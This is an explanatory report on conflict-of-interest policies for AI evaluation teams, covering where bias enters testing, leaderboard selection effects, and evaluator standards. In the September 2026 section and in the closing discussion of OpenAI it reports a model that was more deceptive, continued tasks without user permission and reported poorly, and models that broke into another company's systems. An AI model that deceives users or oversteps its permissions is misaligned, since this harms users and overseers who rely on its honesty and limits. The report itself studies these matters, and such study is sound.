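# Conflict-of-Interest Policies for AI Evaluation Teams

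## Conflicts of interest in AI evaluation: terms and the points where bias enters

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. An AI model is a program that has learned its behaviour from data, such as the language model behind a chatbot. Nobody can tell what a model can do by reading its code, so companies, governments and customers find out mostly by testing. In the simplest evaluations, a grader (whoever designs, runs, scores or approves the evaluation) gives the model a few hundred tasks, marks each answer right or wrong and reports the percentage correct. Other evaluations have people attack the model's safeguards, or let the model work in a simulated company and record whether it oversteps its instructions.

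The people who evaluate an AI model often have a stake in the result. Builders, meaning the people, teams and companies that train a model or gain from its success, run many of the tests and hold the models, logs and data that anyone else would need to test it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the leading AI companies largely control the choice of tests and testers, the payment, and the release and interpretation of results.

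### What hangs on a result

The most visible decision is whether to release a model. In September 2026, OpenAI dropped the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests showed more deception than in its predecessor and found that it sometimes continued tasks without the user's permission, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

Evaluations also affect how tightly a developer needs to guard a model and whom it can let use it. Earlier that month OpenAI had announced that GPT-6 Astra, a model already on the market, had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* explains that the model, with suitable tools, could find new weaknesses in secure systems and work out an attack without human help.

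Evaluation results also support public claims. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) point out in *SOTA or Luck?* that organisations choose models, and researchers claim records, using leaderboards that rank models by test score. Some evaluations are now subject to legal requirements as well. OpenAI (2026) has published a framework that matches its safety practices to California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and to the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. Illinois went further in July 2026 with a statute that, according to Kalkar and colleagues, requires large developers of the most advanced models to undergo a yearly independent audit from 2028, by auditors who do not depend on them financially.

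### A condition that can exist without misconduct

The most careful definition comes from medicine, which has long dealt with doctors and researchers who take drug companies' money. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* describes a conflict of interest as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest will unduly influence judgment about a primary one. In an AI evaluation, the primary interest is an accurate result, and a secondary interest might be the grader's shares, salary or friendships.

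By this definition, a conflict exists whether or not it sways anyone. A grader who owns shares in the builder has a conflict even if they mark every answer fairly. OpenAI's testers also had one because they worked for the company planning the October launch, even though they reported the results that stopped it.

The National Academies chapter argues that it is impractical to judge people with a conflict by their motives or the quality of their work, as they tend to request. An evaluation, like a clinical trial, consists of many small judgments, and nobody can reliably infer a motive from them without an intrusive inquiry. Most people who rely on the work cannot check its quality, and those who can may finish only after the harm has occurred. The argument about quality seems at least as strong for AI, where the builder holds much of the evidence a checker would need.

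Policies often sort conflicts into actual, potential and perceived ones. The OECD's *Guidelines for Managing Conflict of Interest in the Public Service* draws the lines for government officials, and they carry over easily:

- An actual conflict exists when a grader holds shares in a builder and is grading that builder's model.
- A potential conflict exists when the grader holds the shares but works on other companies' models. It becomes actual on the day the builder's model arrives, unless the grader steps aside (recusal).
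- A perceived conflict, which the OECD calls apparent, exists when outsiders have reason to think the grader holds shares, but the grader sold them years ago.

If the grader bends the marks to protect the shares, both texts treat that as a different thing, misconduct, which needs a different procedure.

The National Academies chapter objects to the contrast between actual and perceived conflicts because it can lead people to think that a conflict is "actual" only once somebody has given in to it, and because it allows uninformed suspicion to count as an accusation. The first objection does not apply to the OECD's wording, because it keeps misconduct separate, but the second has some force. A perceived conflict in the OECD's sense is one that the facts would dispel, so the sensible response is to publish them.

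The severity of a conflict also varies. According to the National Academies chapter, it depends on the size of the secondary interest, the length and closeness of the relationship, the grader's freedom of judgment, how much harm a bad decision could do, and who would hold the grader to account. An engineer with a large shareholding who designs a new test for dangerous abilities has a severe conflict by nearly all of these criteria, while a temporary worker who runs a fixed script has a minor one.

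### Money, career, friends and convictions

Financial interests include shares, bonuses and fees. Career interests are harder to define. A grader may want a promotion, or a job at the company whose model they are grading. The OECD guidelines note that many already regard an official's talks about a future job as a conflict of interest in themselves. Personal interests arise from ties to family, friends and former colleagues.

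Ideological interests are the hardest to identify. A grader may be convinced that AI threatens humanity, or that such fears are overblown, and either conviction can affect how they interpret an ambiguous result. Kalkar and colleagues worry that the whole field may share an outlook, because the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the companies' own staff and contractors. They accept that graders will have views, but ask that those views not determine the finding in advance.

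Most policies focus on money. The National Academies chapter defends this focus by arguing that money is easier to count and regulate than other interests, and expressly not by arguing that it corrupts more. A grader can therefore comply fully with a charter (the written rules on which interests graders must disclose, what is forbidden and who decides) and still have a serious conflict of a kind the charter barely covers.

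### Builder, contractor, third party

A developer that evaluates its own model has a clear conflict of interest, but it also has advantages. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, says that internal teams have better access to the relevant material and that their methods were more mature at the time. It also warns that they may be more lenient than outsiders. Where outsiders can repeat a developer's test, the gap between the two results gives a rough idea of how much more lenient the internal team was.

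A contractor is an outside firm that carries out a task set by the builder, and the builder usually decides what happens to the report. A third-party evaluator is an organisation separate from the builder that reaches its own conclusions and is responsible for them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on outside evaluators who work inside AI companies, says these evaluators should be called independent only if they keep full editorial control, disclose and manage their conflicts, and avoid both significant commercial ties and pay that depends on the outcome.

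A firm that has worked for an AI developer as a contractor can evaluate the same developer months later as a third party, while still hoping for another contract. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) thought it obvious that an organisation should not sell services to a developer and later audit it.

### How a result can shift without a false number

An evaluation passes through roughly six steps, and a builder's interest can act at each of them while every published figure stays correct.

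Bias first enters through the choice of tests. A builder whose model is strong at mathematics and weak at refusing harmful requests can run ten mathematics tests and one refusal test. A builder that trails its rivals can appear level with them by picking a test that has become too easy. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), points out that once all models score very high on a test, the scores do little to show which model is better.

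Someone then decides which version of the model to test and how much the tester may see. The tested version may have safeguards that the commercial product lacks. Builders decide who gets access and in what form, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes in its review of earlier research. Many rigorous audits require access to more than the model's answers. Kalkar and colleagues also cite reports of builders demanding results at very short notice. A tester with three days will probably find fewer faults than one with three months, even if both honestly report what they find.

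Bias can also enter during elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's best performance by rewording instructions, adding tools or allowing more attempts. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) provides direct evidence from embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. It compared the models' reported scores with the range of scores that different instructions produce, and found that most were above the median of that range. The paper calls reporting such favorable scores "prompt hacking". It stresses that the practice breaks no submission rule and need not be deliberate, since a team may just report the score from the wording that worked best during development. A builder can also tune its own model for weeks and run a rival's on default settings.

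Graders have to settle doubtful cases, and bias can enter through their choice of which results to recheck. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 tasks, and an automatic scorer misgrades 5 per cent of the correct answers and 5 per cent of the wrong ones. It marks three correct answers wrong and two wrong answers correct, for a score of 59. The model builder's team rechecks only the failures that puzzle it and restores the three correct answers, which raises the score to 62. Each correction is justified, but the score is two points too high because nobody rechecked the passes.

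Interpretation leaves even more room for bias. ISED gives the example of a model that answered 83 out of 100 questions correctly. On a different set of similar questions, it could plausibly score between 74 and 89, so a rival model that scored 87 may not be better. The rival's builder still has an interest in announcing a win, while the first model's builder has an interest in explaining the statistical uncertainty. Announcements of wins are common, and the evidence for them is mostly weak. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, checked 394 pairs of adjacent models on one public leaderboard. In 391 of them, the evidence did not show that the higher-ranked model was better.

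Last, the builder decides what to publish. Even if the tests are sound, a report can mislead by leaving out unfavorable results or the circumstances of testing. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored the disclosure in 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on a scale from 0 to 2. The reports averaged 1.25 on what the evaluation covered, 0.35 on the testers' access and resources, and 0.15 on how the testers were chosen and paid. The low scores show that a reader could rarely have spotted a conflict of interest, but not that the evaluations were bad, since they measure only disclosure.

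### The best of ten

To calculate the effect of selective publication, suppose a builder trains ten variants of a model, each of which would score 70 per cent on an endless supply of questions. On a real test, each score also includes some random error. Assume these errors are independent and follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, which is about right at this level for a test of 500 questions, each marked right or wrong. The builder tests all ten variants and publishes only the best score.

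Each score is 70 plus 2 times a draw from the standard normal distribution. The largest of ten such draws has an expected value of about 1.54 (a University of Washington table gives 1.53875), so the expected published score is

70 + 2 × 1.54 ≈ 73.1.

The excess is 3.1 points, even though the variants are equally good and the builder reported a score its model really obtained. The published score falls below 70 only if all ten variants score below 70, which happens about once in a thousand times. Most of the gain comes from the first few variants, since the expected excess is 1.1 points with two variants and only 4.0 with 27. Yang and Chen recount that Meta tested 27 variants of its Llama 4 model on a public comparison platform before one release. A simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) shows the same inflation under that kind of platform's scoring.

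The assumption of independence matters because variants of one model tend to fail on the same questions. Their luck is therefore partly shared, and the builder gains nothing from the shared part by picking the highest scorer. If the errors of any two variants have correlation ρ, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). Yang and Chen measured this correlation in a family of five related models and got 0.46 or 0.92, depending on whether they treated single questions or whole subjects as the source of luck. In the example, those values would cut the excess to 2.3 or 0.9 points.

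An extra 0.9 points can be enough to take the lead. The top score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points according to Xu and colleagues. They also estimate that the leaders' score of 79.2 per cent is about 0.9 points too high because a ranking puts lucky models on top, before counting any private selection by a builder. Where fresh questions exist, retesting the chosen variant on them is an easy fix, and in the example it brings the expected score back to 70.

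### When the builder prefers a low score

So far the builder has wanted a high score. On a test of whether a model can help make a weapon or break into secure computers, the builder may want a low one, because a high score may bring delay, expensive safeguards or legal duties. Publishing the worst of the ten variants would lower the expected score by as much as publishing the best raises it, to 66.9. But the builder hardly needs to select a variant, because it can put little effort into elicitation. The resulting low score looks the same as one from a model that lacks the ability.

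The direction of bias is not always obvious. Skill at finding software flaws helps sell a coding assistant but also raises its risk rating, so a company may want a high score on its product team's test and a low score on its safety team's. A charter that guards only against inflated scores would miss bias toward low ones.

Procedural enforcement of rules against such bias relies on people to declare and review interests and to report and punish breaches. Machine-checked enforcement relies on software to block a forbidden action, detect it from records or prove that the rules never permit it. Software can keep the training team from seeing the test questions, but access logs will not reveal a friendship or strong belief that a grader has not declared.

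## Separating builders from graders inside an AI company

A company can limit many of these biases by keeping the people who train a model out of its evaluation. The benefit depends on how much results change when the builder controls the testing, and a few public cases give some idea of the size of that change.

### Scores under the builder's control

The most detailed evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a question, get answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to score each model, adjusting for the strength of its opponents. *The Leaderboard Illusion* examined about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that a few companies could test many versions privately and publish only the score they preferred. It counted 27 private versions from Meta,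 10 from Google in early 2025, and none from any academic laboratory.

The researchers then tried it themselves in March 2025, entering two identical copies of one model without telling the site's organisers that they were identical. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models landed between them. On the Arena's scale, a 17-point gap means the higher-rated model would be expected to win only about 52 contests in 100. But a company that could hide the lower score would have climbed four places without improving its model. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models between them.

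It is less clear how much a company gains by testing more versions. In one passage of the paper, the simulated gain is about 100 points from ten versions; in another, it is about 50 points from twenty. A rough calculation gives a smaller figure for luck alone. Each copy's score had a margin of error of about 21 points, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 11 if this is the usual 95 per cent interval. Multiplying that by the 1.54 from the best-of-ten example gives about 17 points for ten identical copies. The simulated versions differed in true quality, so part of their larger gain came from finding a better model, which is a good reason to test several. The paper discloses that some of the researchers also worked for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

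Comparing a builder's score with an outsider's is another way to measure the builder's influence. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its reasoning model o3 could solve over 25 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI, the research institute that had built FrontierMath with OpenAI's funding, later tested the released o3 and got about 10 per cent (Dataconomy, 2025).

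The gap has several innocent explanations. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, had said in December that the result came from internal tests using a lot of computing power, and OpenAI's published results included a lower figure that matched Epoch's. Epoch also used an updated set of problems, according to Candid.Technology. The released model was probably also different from the one tested in December, because it was tuned for use in products. This is supported by a finding from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a separate reasoning test, that the released o3 did significantly worse than the December preview, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*. The gap therefore doesn't prove dishonesty, but OpenAI had a high and a low figure and led with the one that its customers could not reproduce.

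A newer case is OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compares archived copies of the launch announcement. Astra's reported hallucination rate (how often it makes things up) went from 4.2 per cent to 2 per cent and back to 4.2 within about a day. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, OpenAI first reported a score of 87.8 per cent for Fable 5.1, a model from its rival Anthropic, then changed it to 78 and later to 83. Some changes helped Anthropic, including higher scores for two of its models on a health test.

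OpenAI told Forlini that most scores vary by a few points depending on the exact version and test run, and that it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads evaluation research at Snorkel AI, also found late changes unsurprising, though he wanted companies to report what they had changed about the test. The reversals look more like the result of haste than a plan to mislead.

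On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, OpenAI listed 99.99 per cent for Astra. The ARC Prize Foundation ran its own assessment and got 99.9 per cent with a particularly powerful harness (the set of tools the model may use during the test), but 63 per cent with the standard one. This confirmed OpenAI's number and showed that the choice of harness changed the score by about 37 points. OpenAI did disclose on the page that its scores were the maximum at any level of effort. Forlini adds that companies usually copy rivals' scores from public leaderboards, so a launch table may compare one model's score using its best setup with another's using an ordinary one.

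### What insiders can do that outsiders cannot

A company would lose a lot by sending all its testing outside, even though these cases might seem to support doing so. Insiders can test a model while it is still in training, when faults are cheaper to fix. They can also read its logs and ask the engineer who built a component why it behaves oddly. An outsider usually needs a contract and an account before the first test, and may see only the version that the company plans to sell.

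Speed matters when a company produces a new model version every few days. An internal team can rerun the same tests overnight, while an outside evaluator may have time to test only one version, which is out of date by the time the report arrives.

Expertise may be the strongest argument for keeping some graders in-house, especially for tests of dangerous abilities. Drawing out everything a model can do takes practice with that kind of model, so even an impartial grader without it will report a score that is too low and can miss the danger. A company could bring in outside assessors to work with its staff, but it would still need its own people who know the system well. The practical problem is to keep this knowledge while reducing the graders' stake in the result.

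### A separate test team

Companies usually start with separation of duties, under which nobody who trains a model may also grade it. An engineer who has spent months on a model tends to see its failures as mistakes in the test, and so has more reason than a colleague from another team to recheck only the failures.

American banks have long experience with separating builders from graders. They use statistical models to decide who gets a loan or how much capital to hold, and their supervisors have asked them to have each model checked by people who didn't build it. The Federal Reserve issued the best-known guidance, SR 11-7, in 2011. The FDIC, which insures bank deposits, also adopted the guidance, and *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024) contains its version.

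The central idea in the FDIC text is "effective challenge", which depends on incentives, competence and influence. Validators should have no stake in whether the model passes, and they need enough technical skill to find its faults. They also need explicit authority to challenge the builders and a boss with enough standing to get the faults fixed. The text recommends tying validators' pay to the quality of their validations and to how critical and unbiased their reviews are.

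It also warns that people who use a model in their work are less likely to question a result that benefits them, so their objections cannot replace an independent check. The same applies to an AI company's product managers when a test shows that the new model is better than the old one.

The separation need not be complete. The FDIC text allows developers to do some of the validation where they can do it best, provided an independent party critically reviews the work and carries out further checks. An AI company could use a similar arrangement, in which the model team helps with elicitation, since it knows which instructions work, while the test team chooses the tests, marks the answers and repeats a sample of the runs.

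Putting graders on a separate team removes only some of their conflicting incentives. They may own shares, hope for a job on the model team or answer to the executive who promised the launch date. At OpenAI, according to Forlini, different research teams calculate the scores and pass them to a central team, which publishes them. Under this arrangement, the teams that calculate the scores could still be the ones that build the models.

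### Withheld test items

Even an impartial test team will get a misleading score if the builders have seen the questions. Suppose a model can solve 70 per cent of problems of a certain kind, and its builders have seen 50 of the 500 questions on a test. If they train the model until it answers all 50 correctly, the expected score rises to

0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 100 = 73.

That is about as much as the builder gained in the earlier example by publishing the best of ten variants.

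Builders can gain even more from questions that resemble the test. In another experiment in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, researchers trained versions of a model on a fixed budget and varied the share of training data that came from Chatbot Arena. When they raised this share from zero to 70 per cent, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test of similar questions, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. The benefit for other tasks was limited. Keeping the exact questions secret is therefore not enough if builders have thousands of others in the same style. The test team also has to vary the style or check the result on a different kind of test.

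At Google DeepMind, staff outside the model development team run what the company calls assurance evaluations, which inform decisions about release. The company described these tests in its 2023 and 2025 technical reports on the Gemini models. The model team receives the broad findings so that it can fix problems, but does not see the individual questions. It also runs its own tests throughout training, because it needs detailed feedback to improve the models. An internal council on responsibility and safety reviews models before release.

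Keeping test questions from the builders is a sensible design, but readers outside Google have to trust that the company does it properly. A company can share findings so detailed that builders can guess the questions, or reuse the same questions until they are no longer secret. Access controls can help keep builders out of the graders' files, but they cannot stop colleagues from discussing the questions.

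Even when the questions are withheld, builders who receive a score for each of ten variants can still choose the luckiest one. Besides retesting the winner, a company could limit the number of submissions. For Chatbot Arena, *The Leaderboard Illusion* recommended publishing every score permanently and setting a public limit on how many private versions each provider can test at a time, for example three. Both rules would work just as well inside a company, which could give the full list of scores to its board or an auditor.

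### Whom the graders answer to

If the head of testing reports to the head of the product, the product head can influence the tests without changing any scores, by deciding who gets promoted, which tests get funded and when testing has to end. A separate reporting line moves those decisions to someone with less to gain from the launch.

NASA, the American space agency, has gone further than most organisations in this respect. For important software it uses independent verification and validation, usually shortened to IV&V. Verification asks whether the software meets its written requirements, and validation asks whether it does what its users need. NASA defines IV&V as work by an organisation that is independent of the developers in three ways:

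- Technical independence means that the checkers form their own view of the software and do not simply rerun the developers' tests.
- Managerial independence means that the checkers' own managers decide what to examine and what to report.
- Financial independence means that the developers do not control the checkers' budget.

An AI company's test team is most likely to lack the last of these. Its computing power comes from the same supply that trains the models, so a grader who needs a thousand chips for a week has to compete with the people whose work they are grading. A fixed allowance that the model team cannot take back would solve much of this problem.

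NASA's *SWE-141* requires independent verification and validation (IV&V) for all projects in the agency's top category, second-category projects whose payloads belong to the two classes where NASA accepts the least risk, and any other project that the head of a mission directorate selects. NASA's chief of safety and mission assurance weighs any request to relax the requirement, so the project manager cannot waive it alone.

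There is some evidence that the extra layer of checking finds faults. According to NASA's independent verification and validation (IV&V) programme, problems turned up well into the operation of the Space Shuttle and the International Space Station, although the agency's best engineers had worked on both. This is a reason to expect insiders to miss faults, but it comes from the people who do the checking, who have an interest in showing that they are useful. It also does not show how many of those faults an equally skilled team without that independence would have found.

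A National Academies text on independent verification and validation (IV&V) warns that critical deadlines and tight budgets can push managers to cut the checking just when they should expand it. AI companies face both pressures. The workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* nonetheless suggested IV&V as a possible model for independent checks on AI.

Bank supervisors have recently begun to give less weight to organisational structure. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7. It keeps the idea of effective challenge, including enough independence to remain objective, but says the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review, not on the organisation chart. SR 11-7 contained a milder version of this idea, asking supervisors to judge independence by actions and outcomes.

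This is reasonable for a supervisor who can enter a bank and read the reviews. It works less well for AI, because outsiders can usually see at most the organisation chart, not the quality of the work. The new guidance also sets no enforceable standards, and it excludes generative and agentic AI because, according to the Federal Reserve, these systems are new and changing rapidly. KPMG reports that regulators plan to request information about them, but for now the bank rules are only an analogy for such systems, even when banks use them.

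The analogy has another weakness. A bank with a bad model for loan losses will probably lose its own money, so its owners have a reason to want honest validation. When an AI model helps somebody break into a hospital's computers, much of the harm falls on the hospital.

### Who can stop a release

Test results have little effect if nobody has the power to act on them. Under the older bank guidance, a bank should reject a model whose faults are too severe to fix. If a model has serious faults that can be fixed, the bank should forbid or tightly restrict its use until they are resolved. The Federal Reserve now accepts that an urgent business need may justify using a model before validation is complete, with extra attention to the model's limits. An AI company racing a rival can nearly always claim such a need, so a similar exception would need a narrow definition and a named person to approve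 it.

The leading AI companies have generally let graders advise but left the decision to executives. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, company staff run the tests, sometimes with outside help. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership decides, overseen by a board committee on safety and security. OpenAI announced in 2024 that this committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

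The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also had company staff run the tests, and it left the final decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who had to share it with the board. Anthropic appointed Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, as Responsible Scaling Officer. Kaplan had the competence and influence that the bank guidance calls for, but he was not far removed from the building of the models. Anthropic has since revised the policy. Neither framework, in those versions, had a general rule like Google DeepMind's on keeping test questions from the model team.

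There is a case for leaving release decisions with executives, who can weigh a test result against things a grader may not know. A grader with an absolute veto might also use it too freely, since nobody blames graders for the benefits lost when a model isn't released. As a compromise, the head of testing could block a release until the board or one of its committees overruled the block in writing. Executives could then still launch over an objection, but not without the board's knowledge and a written record.

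### Shares held by the graders

AI companies pay many employees partly in shares, including those who work on safety. If a grader owns shares worth $3 million, and a failed evaluation would delay a launch and lower the share price by 2 per cent, reporting the failure would cost the grader $60,000. Forlini mentions that OpenAI may list on the stock market in 2027, which could make such sums easier to see there.

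Critics argue that people who judge whether a model is safe should not hold shares in the company that built it, since avoiding them is one of the most basic precautions. Some safety staff at AI companies have publicly disagreed, saying they do not think about the value of their shares when they argue for something that would cost the company money. The critics reply that people are bad at noticing their own biases, so a grader's sincere report of feeling no pressure is weak evidence that there is none.

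Shares are the easiest of a grader's interests in the company to remove, which is a reason to remove them even if, as another defence holds, money is a small part of the problem. A grader's friends, colleagues and professional standing all depend on the company too, and these ties may well distort judgment more than shares do.

Some employees have promised much of their holdings to charity. This reduces their private gain, but a grader who cares about the charity still wants the share price to rise. A grader who owns shares may be more persuasive inside the company when calling for a delay, because colleagues can see that it would cost the grader money too. Outsiders, however, are more likely to trust a grader with nothing at stake.

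The most serious objection to a ban is that it would hurt recruitment. If graders lose their shares without compensation, safety work will pay much less than building models, and good researchers will take the better-paid jobs. The company could avoid this by making up the difference in cash. It could apply the ban first to those who design the tests for dangerous abilities or sign off on the results, since their conflict is the most severe. Even so, the ban would not cover the executives who make the final decision and often own far more shares than any grader.

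### OpenAI in the autumn of 2026

OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that internal graders can produce a result that stops a launch. The company had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said OpenAI shelved it because it overstepped instructions and reported poorly to users (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model had improved in other ways and gave up less easily on hard tasks, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*.

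Jain also said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the original news report did not identify the evaluations, and calls the decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds. The cancellation came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference.

The decision counts in favour of internal testing, but it is weaker evidence about separation. Rai quotes Jain's reasons without saying who made the decision, so the episode does not show whether the graders could have stopped the launch against executives' wishes. OpenAI's interests were also unusually mixed that month. That summer, its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, and its chief executive had just backed calls for slower development. Another embarrassing incident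 might have harmed the company more than a delay. A better test of the graders' power would be a launch that executives badly wanted and had no such reason to fear.

Soon afterwards David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and published an essay in *The Atlantic*. NDTV Profit's *Inside OpenAI’s Latest Safety Lead Exit* says he had overseen those reports for 12 launches and helped draft the Preparedness Framework. He complained that OpenAI hurried from one launch to the next without enough care and relied on fixing problems after release. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* also mentions the earlier departure of the safety chief Johannes Heidecke and the dismissal of three researchers for breaking rules on sensitive information.

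OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and its shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before supports that. It also said it was working more with external evaluators and improving its monitoring of models during training. Robinson's criticism, as these reports describe it, was about pace and culture, and he did not accuse the company of falsifying a result. Both accounts can be true, because a company can stop one model that clearly fails its tests and still give its graders too little time to find the faults in the next.

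## What evaluators' conflict-of-interest policies require

Outside evaluators can have conflicts of interest even though they have no model launch of their own to protect. Their staff may have worked for the company that built the model, and they may need that company's permission to test its next one. Demand for outside evaluators rose in September 2026, when President Trump unveiled a document in which executives of six AI companies promised to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), these evaluators have much less power than the companies they assess and have no uniform rules on conflicts of interest.

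Evaluators have therefore written rules for themselves. The main standard is the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. Its first version dates from December 2025. *AI Evaluator Forum*, Transluce's invitation to the forum's launch, describes the forum as a network of leading independent evaluation organisations. AEF-1 covers access, computing power, time and methods as well as conflicts of interest, and includes a checklist for each evaluation.

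Three evaluators have also published their own rules. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI systems. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend. SecureBio tests whether models could help someone cause biological harm. It helped write AEF-1, and its own principles expand on that standard.

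### Who is covered and which interests count

Section 2.2 of AEF-1 requires that the builder, which the standard calls the system provider, "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation. The checklist covers particular interests, including whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the builder or a direct competitor. The evaluator must also disclose any stake that a competitor holds in it. Shares, including those held by close family, also count as potential conflicts and can lead to recusal.

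*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) points out that, because this question says "simultaneously", a grader could answer no after leaving the builder last month, finishing a consulting job for it last week or receiving an offer from it this morning. Scientific journals usually ask about a longer period. *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, asks about interests from the 48 months before an author submits a paper.

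Bak-Coleman describes a member of the METR team that assessed Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 who was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR correctly answered "No" to the checklist question about simultaneous employment. METR disclosed the talks in its own report, so a careful reader could find out about them, but the checklist answer did not reveal them. In May 2026, METR published a report on several companies' risks that covered OpenAI and credited a researcher who had recently left OpenAI. According to Bak-Coleman, the report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention the researcher's earlier job.

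A less obvious problem arises when a competitor controls the evaluator, because it can gain from a poor grade for its rival. Section 2.2 forbids control only by the company under evaluation. Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, which OpenAI named in November 2026 as one of its embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside the company. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, though there is no public evidence that it controls the firm. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not stop the assessment. American heart specialists have a stricter rule for the panels that write their treatment guidelines. A panel member with ties to the maker of a competing drug may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations.

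Family ties beyond the household are also hard to capture in a checklist. Bak-Coleman imagines a founder who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister and leaves to start an evaluation organisation. Their father, who was asked to invest in the AI company, funds the new organisation through his charity. None of the checklist's specific questions would reveal any of this.

The general duty in section 2.4 seems to cover these cases, since the sister's shares are plainly a potential conflict. But it relies on the evaluator to recognise the conflict unprompted. A specific question is more useful because the evaluator can answer it without deciding whether the interest matters.

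The evaluators' own rules are shorter. METR promises to reduce conflicts where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports on companies. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) covers anyone "considered to have a financial interest" in the company under evaluation. It doesn't define the phrase or mention family, friends or job offers. SecureBio promises to disclose "other potential conflicts of interest" besides funding.

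These rules are still least developed on political and ideological interests. Kalkar and colleagues consider AEF-1's guidance on financial conflicts strong, but call for more research on how to gauge other kinds.

### Outright bans

Most of these rules manage conflicts through disclosure and forbid only a few things. Apollo and SecureBio refuse any pay that depends on an evaluation's result, while METR takes no pay for its evaluations. Apollo accepts payment under its evaluation contracts but refuses grants and investments from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate. METR refuses donations made or directed by employees of the leading AI companies, which a ban on company money alone would still allow.

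The AI Evaluator Forum's later rules for embedded evaluators go further than section 2.2. Its open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has more than 100 signatories, says that no leading AI company should own or govern such an evaluator or have other significant business with it. This covers competitors as well as the company under evaluation, so it would exclude an evaluator owned by a competitor, though not clearly one in which a competitor held a small stake. Kalkar and colleagues would also ban evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate, much as American law already bans financial auditors from selling certain services to the companies they audit.

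### Who decides, and who finds out

Under a charter, someone has to decide whether an interest is serious, and the published rules are vague about who. Apollo's wording implies that someone considers whether a colleague has a financial interest, but doesn't say who. METR promises to reduce conflicts "where possible" without saying who judges what is possible. Under AEF-1, the evaluator reports on itself. This is unsurprising in small organisations, but the person who decides may be the one who negotiated the evaluation with the builder and wants it to go ahead.

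Confidentiality can limit disclosure. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy, from public information to information shared with only a few people inside METR. The levels apply to METR's relationships with AI companies and its funding as well as to technical secrets. Companies would be unlikely to share unreleased models without some such protection, but readers often need to know the terms of a relationship to judge a conflict. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, note that developers usually grant access to non-public information under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. They want mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, and standard terms so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor.

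### FrontierMath and the timing of disclosure

FrontierMath, the set of mathematics problems used to produce OpenAI's disputed o3 score, is a good test of disclosure rules because its funding eventually became public. Epoch AI presented FrontierMath in November 2024 without mentioning that OpenAI had paid for it. Epoch added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to its paper around 20 December, when OpenAI announced o3's score.

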